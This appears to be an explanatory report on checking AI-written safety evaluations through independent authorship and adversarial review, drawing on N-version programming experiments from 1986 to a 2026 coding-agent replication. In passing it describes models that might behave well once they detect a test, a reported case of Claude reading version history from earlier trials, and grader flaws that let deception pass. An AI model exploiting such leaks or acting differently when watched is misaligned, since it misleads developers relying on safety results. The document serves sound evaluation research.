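# Independent authors and adversarial reviewers for AI-written evaluations

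## AI-written safety evaluations and the two ways of checking them

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input, recording what it does and applying a rule to decide whether it succeeded. Safety evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to do it, such as helping a stranger write malware or deceiving its users. Developers rely on the results when they decide whether to release a model, and a faulty evaluation can mislead them with either a false pass, where an unsafe model is judged safe, or a false alarm, where a safe model is judged unsafe.

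Writing a good evaluation takes experts a long time, and AI systems now do a good deal of the work. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that starts from a researcher's written description of a behaviour. AI models then invent scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, play the user, simulate any software the scenario needs and score the resulting conversations. The researchers used the tool to produce evaluations of four behaviours and run them on 16 models in a few days. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent (an AI system that works through many steps with software tools) write whole benchmarks, which are published evaluations that researchers use to compare many models on a fixed set of tasks. In one of their settings, the agent also chose what to measure. An evaluation counts as AI-written when an AI system produced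 all or most of its tasks, code or grading rules.

AI-written evaluations are uneven in quality. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 agents, and without special guidance the code ran successfully only 30% of the time. *AutoDataBench* (2026) gives agents the smaller job of writing one new task for an existing benchmark, to the standard that a working data pipeline would accept. No agent scored above 20 out of 100 in the default 45 minutes. An author could also add a flaw on purpose, but honest mistakes are the first concern because they need no motive.

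### The parts of an evaluation, with a mistake in each

Suppose a developer asks an AI system to write a test of whether a model deceives its users. The AI system chooses a customer service setting, where the model under test works as a shop's support assistant with access to a refund database. Customers ask the model whether their money is on the way. Sometimes the refund has failed, and the model could claim otherwise. The AI system writes 100 such conversations. An evaluation like this has five parts: a question, tasks, an environment, a grader and a pass rule.

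The *question* is what the evaluation should find out, which here depends on what "deceives" means. The simplest definition, telling the customer something false, would include a model that misreads the database and gives the wrong date, but exclude one that creates a false impression through carefully chosen true statements. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a narrower concept, strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes plain error and hallucination, but it is difficult to test for because it depends on the model's beliefs and goals. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of 1,532 test cases in professional settings, addresses part of this difficulty by stating the facts of each task explicitly, which helps researchers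 distinguish a lie from a lack of ability.

The next part of an evaluation is its *tasks*, the individual situations with their instructions. To make lying tempting, the author might begin each conversation by telling the model that it is Max, a support agent who will lose his job if refunds go up. If the model lies while playing Max, the evaluation records a deception. But a model that thinks its instructions are fiction may not intend to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security incident to hide from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its own posture and steady voice before assuring the president that all was well. MASK's procedure would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed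 the scene was real.

The *environment* is everything the model can see and act on while it works, including the database, the files and the simulated customer. If the author forgets to clear it between conversations, the model might find a folder with the graded records of earlier runs. A model that reads them learns that it is being tested for honesty about failed refunds, and it may behave well for that reason alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a similar leak in some internal evaluations, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from previous trials.

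A *grader* decides whether a given conversation counts as deception, and may be a program, a model or a person. The AI author may well plan a sensible grader, in which a judge model compares the conversation with the database record and checks whether the customer was misinformed. It may then write code that only searches for the words "refund failed", which gives full marks for honesty to an assistant that says "I see no sign that the refund failed". Zhou and colleagues observed this in the coding assistants, which planned careful rubrics and then implemented keyword counts. Human authors also make grading mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…" and some task descriptions were ambiguous. After Anthropic fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, the score was 95%.

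Finally, the *pass rule* turns grades into a verdict. Gupta and colleagues score each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and report the share that score at least 7. The AI author might borrow this scale and declare a model safe if fewer than 5% of the 100 conversations score at least 7. Suppose the refund failed in 20 of those conversations. A model that lies in four of the 20 has lied in 20% of the cases where the refund failed, but it passes because its overall rate is 4%. *DecepEval* guards against such dilution by pairing a neutral version of each test case with one that contains an inducement to deceive. Inducements raised the rate of deception in the nine models its researchers tested, even where the rate without them was low.

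### A second author or a hostile reviewer

One way to check AI-written safety evaluations is redundant authorship, in which several authors each write an evaluation of the same property without seeing one another's work. The authors can be people, teams or model families (models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model). The other is adversarial review, in which people or AI systems try to show that a finished evaluation gives wrong results.

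A second author asked to test whether a model deceives its users may not think of customer service. It might test whether a coding assistant admits to having skipped a step, or whether a financial adviser keeps quiet about a fee. Comparing these tests with the refund test makes the first author's choices easier to see. The first author assumed that deception consists of false statements and occurs when a customer asks a direct question. Someone who read only the refund test could easily miss both assumptions, because the tasks and the grader apply them consistently.

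There is some evidence that such choices vary with the author. When Gupta and colleagues gave different models the same definition of political bias and asked for test questions, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did. The choice of model to conduct the conversations also mattered. The researchers instructed one target model to become steadily peppier during a conversation, and compared its scores with those of the same model without the instruction. The scores differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, and by around six when other models did. A developer who had used only GPT-5 would have had little reason to suspect that the evaluation was missing most of the effect.

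A reviewer reads the evaluation itself and can point to specific faults. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a judge model inspected draft benchmarks and sent its criticisms back to the agent that wrote them. One draft was about whether an author's rebuttal answers a referee's objection, and its supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes that gave the answers away. Two other tasks relied on programming errors so familiar that the models had probably memorised the fix. The agent listed one source as a textbook chapter on causal inference, but the stored file was the home page of a school of public health. Scores are a poor substitute for such reading because, as Li and colleagues point out, a broken task, an impossible requirement and a badly specified grader all produce the same low score as a problem that is merely hard.

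A competent reviewer of the refund test should catch the uncleared folder, the keyword search and the diluted pass rule. The reviewer is less likely to challenge the definition of deception, although one with a broad enough brief could. It also matters who reviews the test. Li and colleagues used one model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, both to write the benchmarks and to judge their quality. Its criticisms were specific and often useful, but if the model misunderstood the subject when writing a benchmark, it could miss the error when reviewing it.

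A reviewer may report a flaw that does not exist, and two authors may differ for good reasons. Both defences therefore need an expert to decide whether a reported flaw or a disagreement points to a real problem. This adjudication makes up much of the work in both defences.

### Why a vote does not work

Redundant authorship has a precedent in software engineering called N-version programming. N teams write the same program from one specification, all the programs receive the same input, and the system takes the majority output. If two programs compute 40 and the third computes 41, the system outputs 40. The vote makes sense because all three programs compute the same quantity from the same input.

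A developer can compare the conclusions that different evaluations reach about the same models, either as verdicts (this model passes, that one fails) or as rankings, but can't compare the evaluations item by item. Conversation 37 in the refund test has no counterpart in a test about skipped steps in programming, so there are no matching results to put to a vote. Grading is a partial exception, because three graders can read the same conversation and vote on whether it contains a deception. However, they share the question, the tasks, the environment and the pass rule, along with any mistakes in those.

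Social scientists have long tested whether measures of the same thing agree, a property they call convergent validity. According to *BenchBrowser* (2026), two benchmarks that test the same skill should rank models similarly. Safety benchmarks often don't. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, and computed the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the models. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was often near zero or negative among benchmarks of bias, among benchmarks of refusal, and among benchmarks of the ability to detect unsafe content. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that four benchmarks ranked twelve models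 no more consistently than random orderings would. However, those four cover three different kinds of risk, so it is not clear that they should agree.

If a model passes the refund test and fails the one about skipped steps, one of the tests may be broken, or both may be sound and measure different things. Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as evidence of poor construction, because many safety concepts have several dimensions and benchmark makers seldom say which they mean. The models may also be inconsistent. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments. The rankings barely carried over from one environment to another (mean correlation 0.055), and the researchers concluded that the models have no stable propensity to manipulate. If the same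 is true of deception, two sound evaluations of it could disagree indefinitely.

Agreement between two authors' evaluations also needs careful interpretation, because they may agree only because both leave the grading to a language model. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict similar rankings.

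Comparing evaluations is also harder than comparing programs because engineers can run rival programs on a million inputs, while evaluations can be compared only on the models that exist and that somebody can afford to run. Results from a small set of models can mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two measures of agent safety had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safe behaviour. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

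### The arithmetic of independent failures

How much extra authors help depends on whether their evaluations tend to fail on the same models. Failures are independent when knowing that one evaluation fails on a model does not change the chance that another fails on it. Suppose three authors each write a deception test, and each test wrongly passes a deceptive model 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three tests pass the model with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Exactly two pass it with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, so the chance that a majority passes it is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

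Suppose also that each test raises a false alarm on 10% of honest models. If the developer treats any alarm as grounds for holding a model back, an honest model must pass all three tests. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so 27.1% of honest models set off at least one alarm.

| Rule for calling a model unsafe | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation alone | 10% | 10% |
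| Any one of three raises an alarm | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three raise an alarm | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The "any alarm" rule suits safety decisions in that it allows few false passes, which may put a dangerous model into use, whereas a false alarm leads to an investigation. But the rule also sends more than a quarter of honest models to adjudication. The majority rule produces fewer false passes and fewer false alarms than a single evaluation, but it allows 28 times as many false passes as the "any alarm" rule.

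These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the tests fail independently. Suppose 1% of deceptive models deceive in a way that none of the three tests can catch, perhaps because all three authors thought only of false statements. If each test still misses 10% of deceptive models overall and its other failures are independent, about 1.1% of deceptive models pass all three tests, roughly ten times the earlier figure. The second and third evaluations add nothing if all three fail on exactly the same models, because every rule in the table then gives 10% false passes.

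Anthropic gives a similar warning about repeated trials of a single agent. By the same multiplication, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time should succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time, but if several trials fail because the machine has too little memory, they are not independent. Authors who never see each other's work may still share training data, a textbook, or an everyday idea of what a lie looks like. In the 1980s, researchers found that human programmers working separately did not fail independently. The later cases test whether the people and models that write evaluations do.

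## The Knight–Leveson experiment: 27 programs and their shared failures

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. Engineers already protected hardware by installing spare components, but a spare copy of a program contains the same programming mistakes as the original. Chen and Avizienis therefore wanted separate teams to write separate programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace the idea to the old belief that two heads are better than one. They think Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two human computers.

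If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a majority vote fails on about three inputs in a million. Avizienis hoped to use such voting to build reliable systems from programs that nobody had thoroughly tested. Other engineers wanted to test programs by running two of them on a huge number of inputs and assuming that the output was right wherever they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the correct answers. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the Swedish railways used a similar pair in Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

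All of this depended on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input. Earlier experimenters had either assumed this or noticed shared errors but couldn't tell whether they were more common than expected by chance.

### A million radar inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They suspected that people who solve a hard problem separately tend to make the same mistakes. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a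 circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

The researchers tried to keep the specification from causing the errors. They rewrote it to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment with the same problem had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and they answered questions only by email so that nobody would pick up a hint in conversation. If a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to every student.

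Students had 15 worked examples for debugging. A finished program had to pass 200 random test cases before it could enter the experiment. Each program faced a different set of 200, because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes that the researchers were looking for. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results (the launch decision and the intermediate steps) with those of a 28th "gold" program that had already been tested on several million cases. They counted any discrepancy as a failure.

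The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average failure rate was about 0.07%.

However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343 and four on 242. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

To compare this with chance, suppose program *i* fails with probability pᵢ. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

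P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the programs fail independently, the same failure rates also give the probability P₁ that exactly one program fails, and the probability that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the observed rates, this is about 0.000127, or 127 inputs in a million. Coincident failures were roughly ten times as common as that. Knight and Leveson divided the excess by its expected standard deviation, about 11 inputs, and got a test statistic of 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

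Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the overall figure suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If two programs with those failure rates failed independently, they would share about 0.3 failures in a million inputs. The students at the two universities had different teachers and mostly did not know each other, so taking the same class cannot explain this overlap.

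### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosine of a very small angle hardly changes as the angle grows, so a comparison of limited precision can treat two different angles as equal. More than one programmer also made a mistake in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction (an angle of zero) or in opposite directions (180 degrees), and these programmers forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

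Both mistakes came from a gap in the programmer's knowledge of mathematics. By contrast, one program used the wrong index in a function call, a slip that caused 1,297 failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may catch most faults peculiar to one programmer, while common misconceptions survive because they are harder to detect. If so, careful quality control would leave programs with fewer faults, but a larger proportion of them would be shared.

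Susan Brilliant joined Knight and Leveson for a fuller study, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). They found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, and concluded that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They also found apparently different errors that made programs fail on the same inputs.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains one way unrelated errors can coincide. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any one of 15 conditions holds. A program that wrongly evaluates condition 3 as false still gives the right output whenever another condition holds, so the error becomes visible only when the other 14 are false. An unrelated error in condition 9 of a second program also becomes visible only when the other conditions are false. The two errors therefore tend to appear on the same inputs, although the programmers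 made different mistakes.

The launch specification contains many "or" operations of this kind. Bishop calculates that they could make coincident failures 10 to 100 times as frequent as independence predicts, and he thinks the launch problem may be close to a worst case. A tenfold excess is therefore not enough to show that programmers think alike. The faults themselves, such as the comparison of cosines in four programs, are better evidence of that.

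### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that programmers who work in complete isolation can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For each input x, t(x) is the proportion of them whose programs fail on it. An easy input might have t(x) = 0, and a confusing one t(x) = 0.5.

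Now choose two programmers at random. On a particular input x, each of their programs fails with probability t(x), and because the programmers had no contact, both fail with probability t(x) × t(x) = t(x)². The chance that both fail on an input drawn at random from those the system will meet is the average of this quantity, E[t²]. The variance of t is by definition E[t²] − E[t]², so

P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t).

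The average failure rate of a single program is E[t], so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate of E[t]². A variance can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as that. The rates are equal only if every input that occurs is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 10% of inputs have t = 0.5 and the rest have t = 0. A single program fails on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, which is ten times as many. The variance of t accounts for the other 2.25 percentage points.

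| Event | If failures were independent | With 10% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 5% | 5% |
| Two programs both fail | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Three programs all fail | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.725% | 5% |

A majority vote doesn't lower the failure rate here. On a hard input each program is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority, so the system fails on 5% of all inputs, just as a single program does. If t on the hard inputs rises to 0.6, voting raises the failure rate. A single program then fails on 6% of all inputs and a vote of three on about 6.5%, and the rate climbs towards 10% as more programs are added.

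Eckhardt and Lee expected real software to be less extreme. In their main illustration, nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Adding programs helps in this case, but more slowly than it would if the programs failed independently. It takes 17 programs, instead of five, to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion.

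These are averages over all the pairs or groups of programs that a developer might get. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, but usually no one can estimate more than the average beforehand.

### Programs written by different methods

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programmers who work in different ways. An input that is hard for people using method A may be easy for people using method B, so each method needs its own function, t_A(x) and t_B(x). For one program made by each method,

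P(both fail) = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and two programs can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that each method has its own hard tenth of the inputs, with t = 0.5 there as in the earlier example. If the two hard sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together, and the covariance is −0.0025. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the programs fail together on 0.05 × 0.5² = 1.25% of all inputs, which is still five times the independent rate. The joint failure rate is no higher than the independent rate only if the methods share at most a tenth of their hard inputs.

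Negative covariance does occur. Bishop describes an experiment with programs for a nuclear reactor protection system in which researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so much more often than chance would predict, and others much less often. In the strongly negative pairs, one fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other only a wrong "0". The correct output is the same for both programs, so they could never both be wrong at once.

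It is less clear how to bring this about on purpose. Several experiments used different programming languages to vary the method, but according to Bishop, the choice of language had little effect on how many design or specification faults the programs shared.

### The dispute with the N-version school

The 1986 result drew criticism for years, nearly all of it from Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They were defending their own work, but many of their answers rest on published figures that a reader can check.

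Avizienis objected that the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers", not N-version programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the procedure in Avizienis's earlier papers. Their programs also had an average failure rate of 0.07%, compared with 27% in Kelly's experiment with 18 programs, although they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They accepted that students are a poor substitute for professionals but pointed out that the UCLA experiments used students too. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program shared failures with the program of a student who had none.

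Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agree, but the tests were only a condition of entry to the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. More testing probably wouldn't have helped with the shared failures either. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson suspect that misconceptions common among programmers are also common among testers.

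The critics also had their own result from a UCLA experiment, in which teams wrote six flight-control programs in six programming languages. The researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults can't settle the question, because a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input. For example, four programs contained the cosine mistake, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs. The UCLA team had not published an analysis of failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson add that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, so the six programs were close to being one design in six languages.

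Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the statistical question. A NASA-led team that included Kelly later tested 20 programs for an aircraft sensor system and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Bishop reports that a vote of three of those programs failed, on average, only a quarter as often as a single program.

The critics were right that the development process matters. Researchers at the University of Iowa and Rockwell later ran a flight-control experiment using a stricter version of the UCLA method, with far more acceptance testing. Bishop puts the average gain from a vote of three at about 13 times after the first round of acceptance tests. After the second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Better programs shared fewer faults, although dependent failures still limited the gain. Knight and Leveson's conclusion applied to one program.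 They had never claimed that voting was useless, but they advised against relying on it in critical systems whose safety calculations assumed independence.

### Several ordinary programs or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that a vote among several ordinary programs may be a better use of money than one excellent program, even if the programs sometimes fail together. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) restates his argument and examines it with the 1986 data. The average program in the experiment failed on 0.070% of inputs, and the average vote of three failed on 0.0037%, which is 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than the average program. A 19-fold improvement is still hard to achieve by spending the same money on a single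 program, and Hatton judged that the best development methods improve on ordinary ones by less than voting does.

Hatton also argued that the advantage of voting grows as programs become more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues dispute this. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of the 27 programs one at a time and recalculating the gain from voting. It fell from a factor of 19 to 7 after they removed four programs, then rose irregularly to 92 after they removed 15. In the data from the 20 NASA programs, which ran under six different conditions, the smallest gain (a factor of about 2) came in the condition where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer the question, but the opposite trends show that nobody can assume the advantage grows with reliability.

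Limited time may also favour a single program. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes an analysis by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who compared writing one program with dividing the same effort among three and almost always preferred one. His argument is weaker if extra programs take little effort to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have now made them cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again, including by repeating the 1986 experiment with coding agents.

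### Evaluation authors who share a brief

Eckhardt and Lee's model applies to evaluations if x is the AI model under test and t(x) is the proportion of possible authors whose evaluations would wrongly pass it. The three deception tests would each still miss 10% of deceptive models if every author's test caught the same 80% and each of the remaining models was missed by half of all authors' tests. Then 0.2 × 0.5³ = 2.5% of deceptive models would pass all three tests, compared with 0.1% if the tests were independent, and 10% would pass a majority, as many as would pass one test alone. In this situation, holding a model back after any single alarm is much safer than voting, and adding more authors continues to reduce the false passes.

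Adding authors does not help if the mistake is in the brief they all received. If the brief mentions only false statements, every author's evaluation will miss a model that misleads people with true statements, so t(x) = 1 for that model whether there are three authors or 300. Knight and Leveson had removed the known faults from their specification, and their programs still shared failures. Most evaluation authors will start from a less carefully prepared brief.

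In other N-version experiments, the specification was a major source of shared faults. Bishop reports that only 12 of the 104 faults in three reactor programs at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre came from the specification, but that it caused ten of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a study of 20 programs with 61 distinct faults. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and ambiguities in the specification caused the only two that were hard to detect.

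Comparing independently written evaluations can reveal an ambiguous brief. When teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for the same reactor protection system, comparing the programs revealed seven faults, all of which came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five affected only one program because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and the resulting disagreements exposed the problem. If a brief is clear but wrong, the authors all follow it and their evaluations agree, so comparing them doesn't expose the error.

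Keeping authors apart can make a faulty brief harder to correct. Littlewood and colleagues explain that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted conversation between software and system engineers, an important way of finding mistakes in the requirements. An evaluation author who isn't allowed to talk to anyone can't ask a deception researcher whether a misleading but true answer should count. Knight and Leveson's procedure of written questions, with corrections sent to everyone, avoids some of this difficulty, but it also sends any wrong correction to everyone.

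A developer could give each author a different brief, but the briefs have to differ in more than wording. Kelly and Avizienis prepared specifications in three languages for an N-version experiment, but the same person wrote all three, and Knight and Leveson described the independence as "syntactic only". Three paraphrases of one definition of deception would have the same weakness. Authors who write their own definitions are less likely to share an omission, but more of their disagreements will need adjudication.

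## The same experiment with coding agents in 2026

Knight and Leveson suspected that their programmers' programs failed together because people tend to misunderstand the same things. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions too. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) warned that models might share weaknesses, as programmers taught in similar ways do. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, from the same month, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students.

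### 69 attempts and 48 working programs

A coding agent is a model together with software that lets it edit files and run code. Ron and colleagues used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, across five such systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Every agent received the original launch specification word for word, along with 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers at limited precision. The prompt did not suggest an algorithm. Each model wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts.

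As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. In the other 21 attempts, the agent never produced the required program in 12, the program crashed immediately in five, and it gave a wrong answer in four. Cursor succeeded in all six of its attempts and Gemini in eight of 15. Shape of Code points out that the agents got no chance to repair a rejected program.

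Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program they had written and checked themselves. Twenty-seven programs never failed. Another 20 failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs each, and the worst failed on 10,469, about 1%. On average, a program failed on 387.44 inputs, or 0.039%, compared with 0.07% for the students' programs. The lower rate doesn't show that agents program better than people. According to Shape of Code, later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, perhaps because Knight and Leveson had used students.

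Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number would have been 115.36. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson used comes to 29.2, far above the 2.576 that Ron and colleagues required to reject independence.

The excess is 3.7-fold, compared with tenfold in 1986, but the worst program lowers this figure. That program failed so often that chance alone predicts about 85 coincident failures between it and the other programs. Without it, the same calculation predicts about 31 coincident failures in total, and the excess is roughly 14-fold.

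### The circle through three points

The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different agent system made little difference: 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems matched exactly (55%), as did 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65%). More than half of the pairs written in different languages also matched exactly. The only way 21 programs can produce 121 exact matches is if 16 of them failed on the same inputs, which gives 120 pairs, and two others matched each other.

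Most of the failures came from two of the 15 launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 holds if some set of three radar points, spaced a given number of points apart, "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. To check this, a program must find the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

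The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but they can be very different if the triangle is flat. For example, the smallest circle around the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The circle through all three points has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13, because the points are almost in a line. If the specified radius is 8, the three points fit inside a circle of that size, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

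This mistake rarely changes the output. Condition 9 is met if at least one set of three points fails to fit, so a wrong verdict on a flat triangle has no effect when another set meets the condition. The published totals imply that the 16 matching programs each failed on the same 419 inputs in a million. A program with that failure rate has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems wrong for the circle mistake, since the specification plainly states the condition as whether the points fit inside a circle and never mentions a circle through them. The agents either didn't know the relevant geometry or failed to apply it. The students' shared mistakes about cosines and straight lines were similar.

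Conditions 3 and 10 are more plausibly ambiguous. They concern the angle formed by three points, which the specification allows a programmer to measure either clockwise or counterclockwise. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function uses only six significant digits, and in very close cases the two directions give different answers. The Gemini 3.1 Pro programs that failed here measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program. Ron and colleagues counted these disagreements as failures, although the specification permitted both directions.

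### One bad program and one common mistake

To test whether voting still helps, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

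Much of the benefit of voting comes from outvoting the worst program, which accounts for 56% of all failures. Without it, the programs would average about 173 failures each. Any two other programs outvote it on inputs where it alone is wrong. More than half of the programs had no failures, so voting could not improve on them.

Voting helps much less with the circle mistake. The published totals add up if two more programs, one of them the worst, also failed on the 419 inputs where the group of 16 failed. That would make 18 of the 48 programs (37.5%) wrong on each of those inputs. A vote of three would be wrong 31% of the time, and a vote of five about 27%. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, t(x), the proportion of programs that fail on input x, would be 0.375 for these inputs and close to zero for almost all others.

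Voting helped the students' programs far more than the agents'. In the 1986 data, a vote of three programs failed 19 times less often than the average program, while the agents' votes failed only three times less often. A vote among agents failed on about 0.013% of inputs and a vote among students on 0.0037%, even though the agents' programs were more reliable on average. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs. But no input in 1986 caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, and the agents' most common mistake was more widely shared.

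A developer could also investigate whenever three programs disagree, instead of taking the majority output. On the 419 difficult inputs, three programs chosen at random would all be right about 23% of the time, all be wrong about 5% of the time, and disagree the remaining 72% of the time. Investigating every disagreement would leave only the 5% undetected, provided the investigator always reached the right answer, which would take a little geometry for these inputs.

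Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and ran each combination of system, model and language only once. They expect repeating the experiment would change the exact counts. The launch problem has also been public for decades, so some models may have been trained on it or on solutions to it.

### Gain achieved and gain possible

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied many more problems with less capable models. Twelve models, among them GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers used three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model tried every combination of problem, language and prompt five times.

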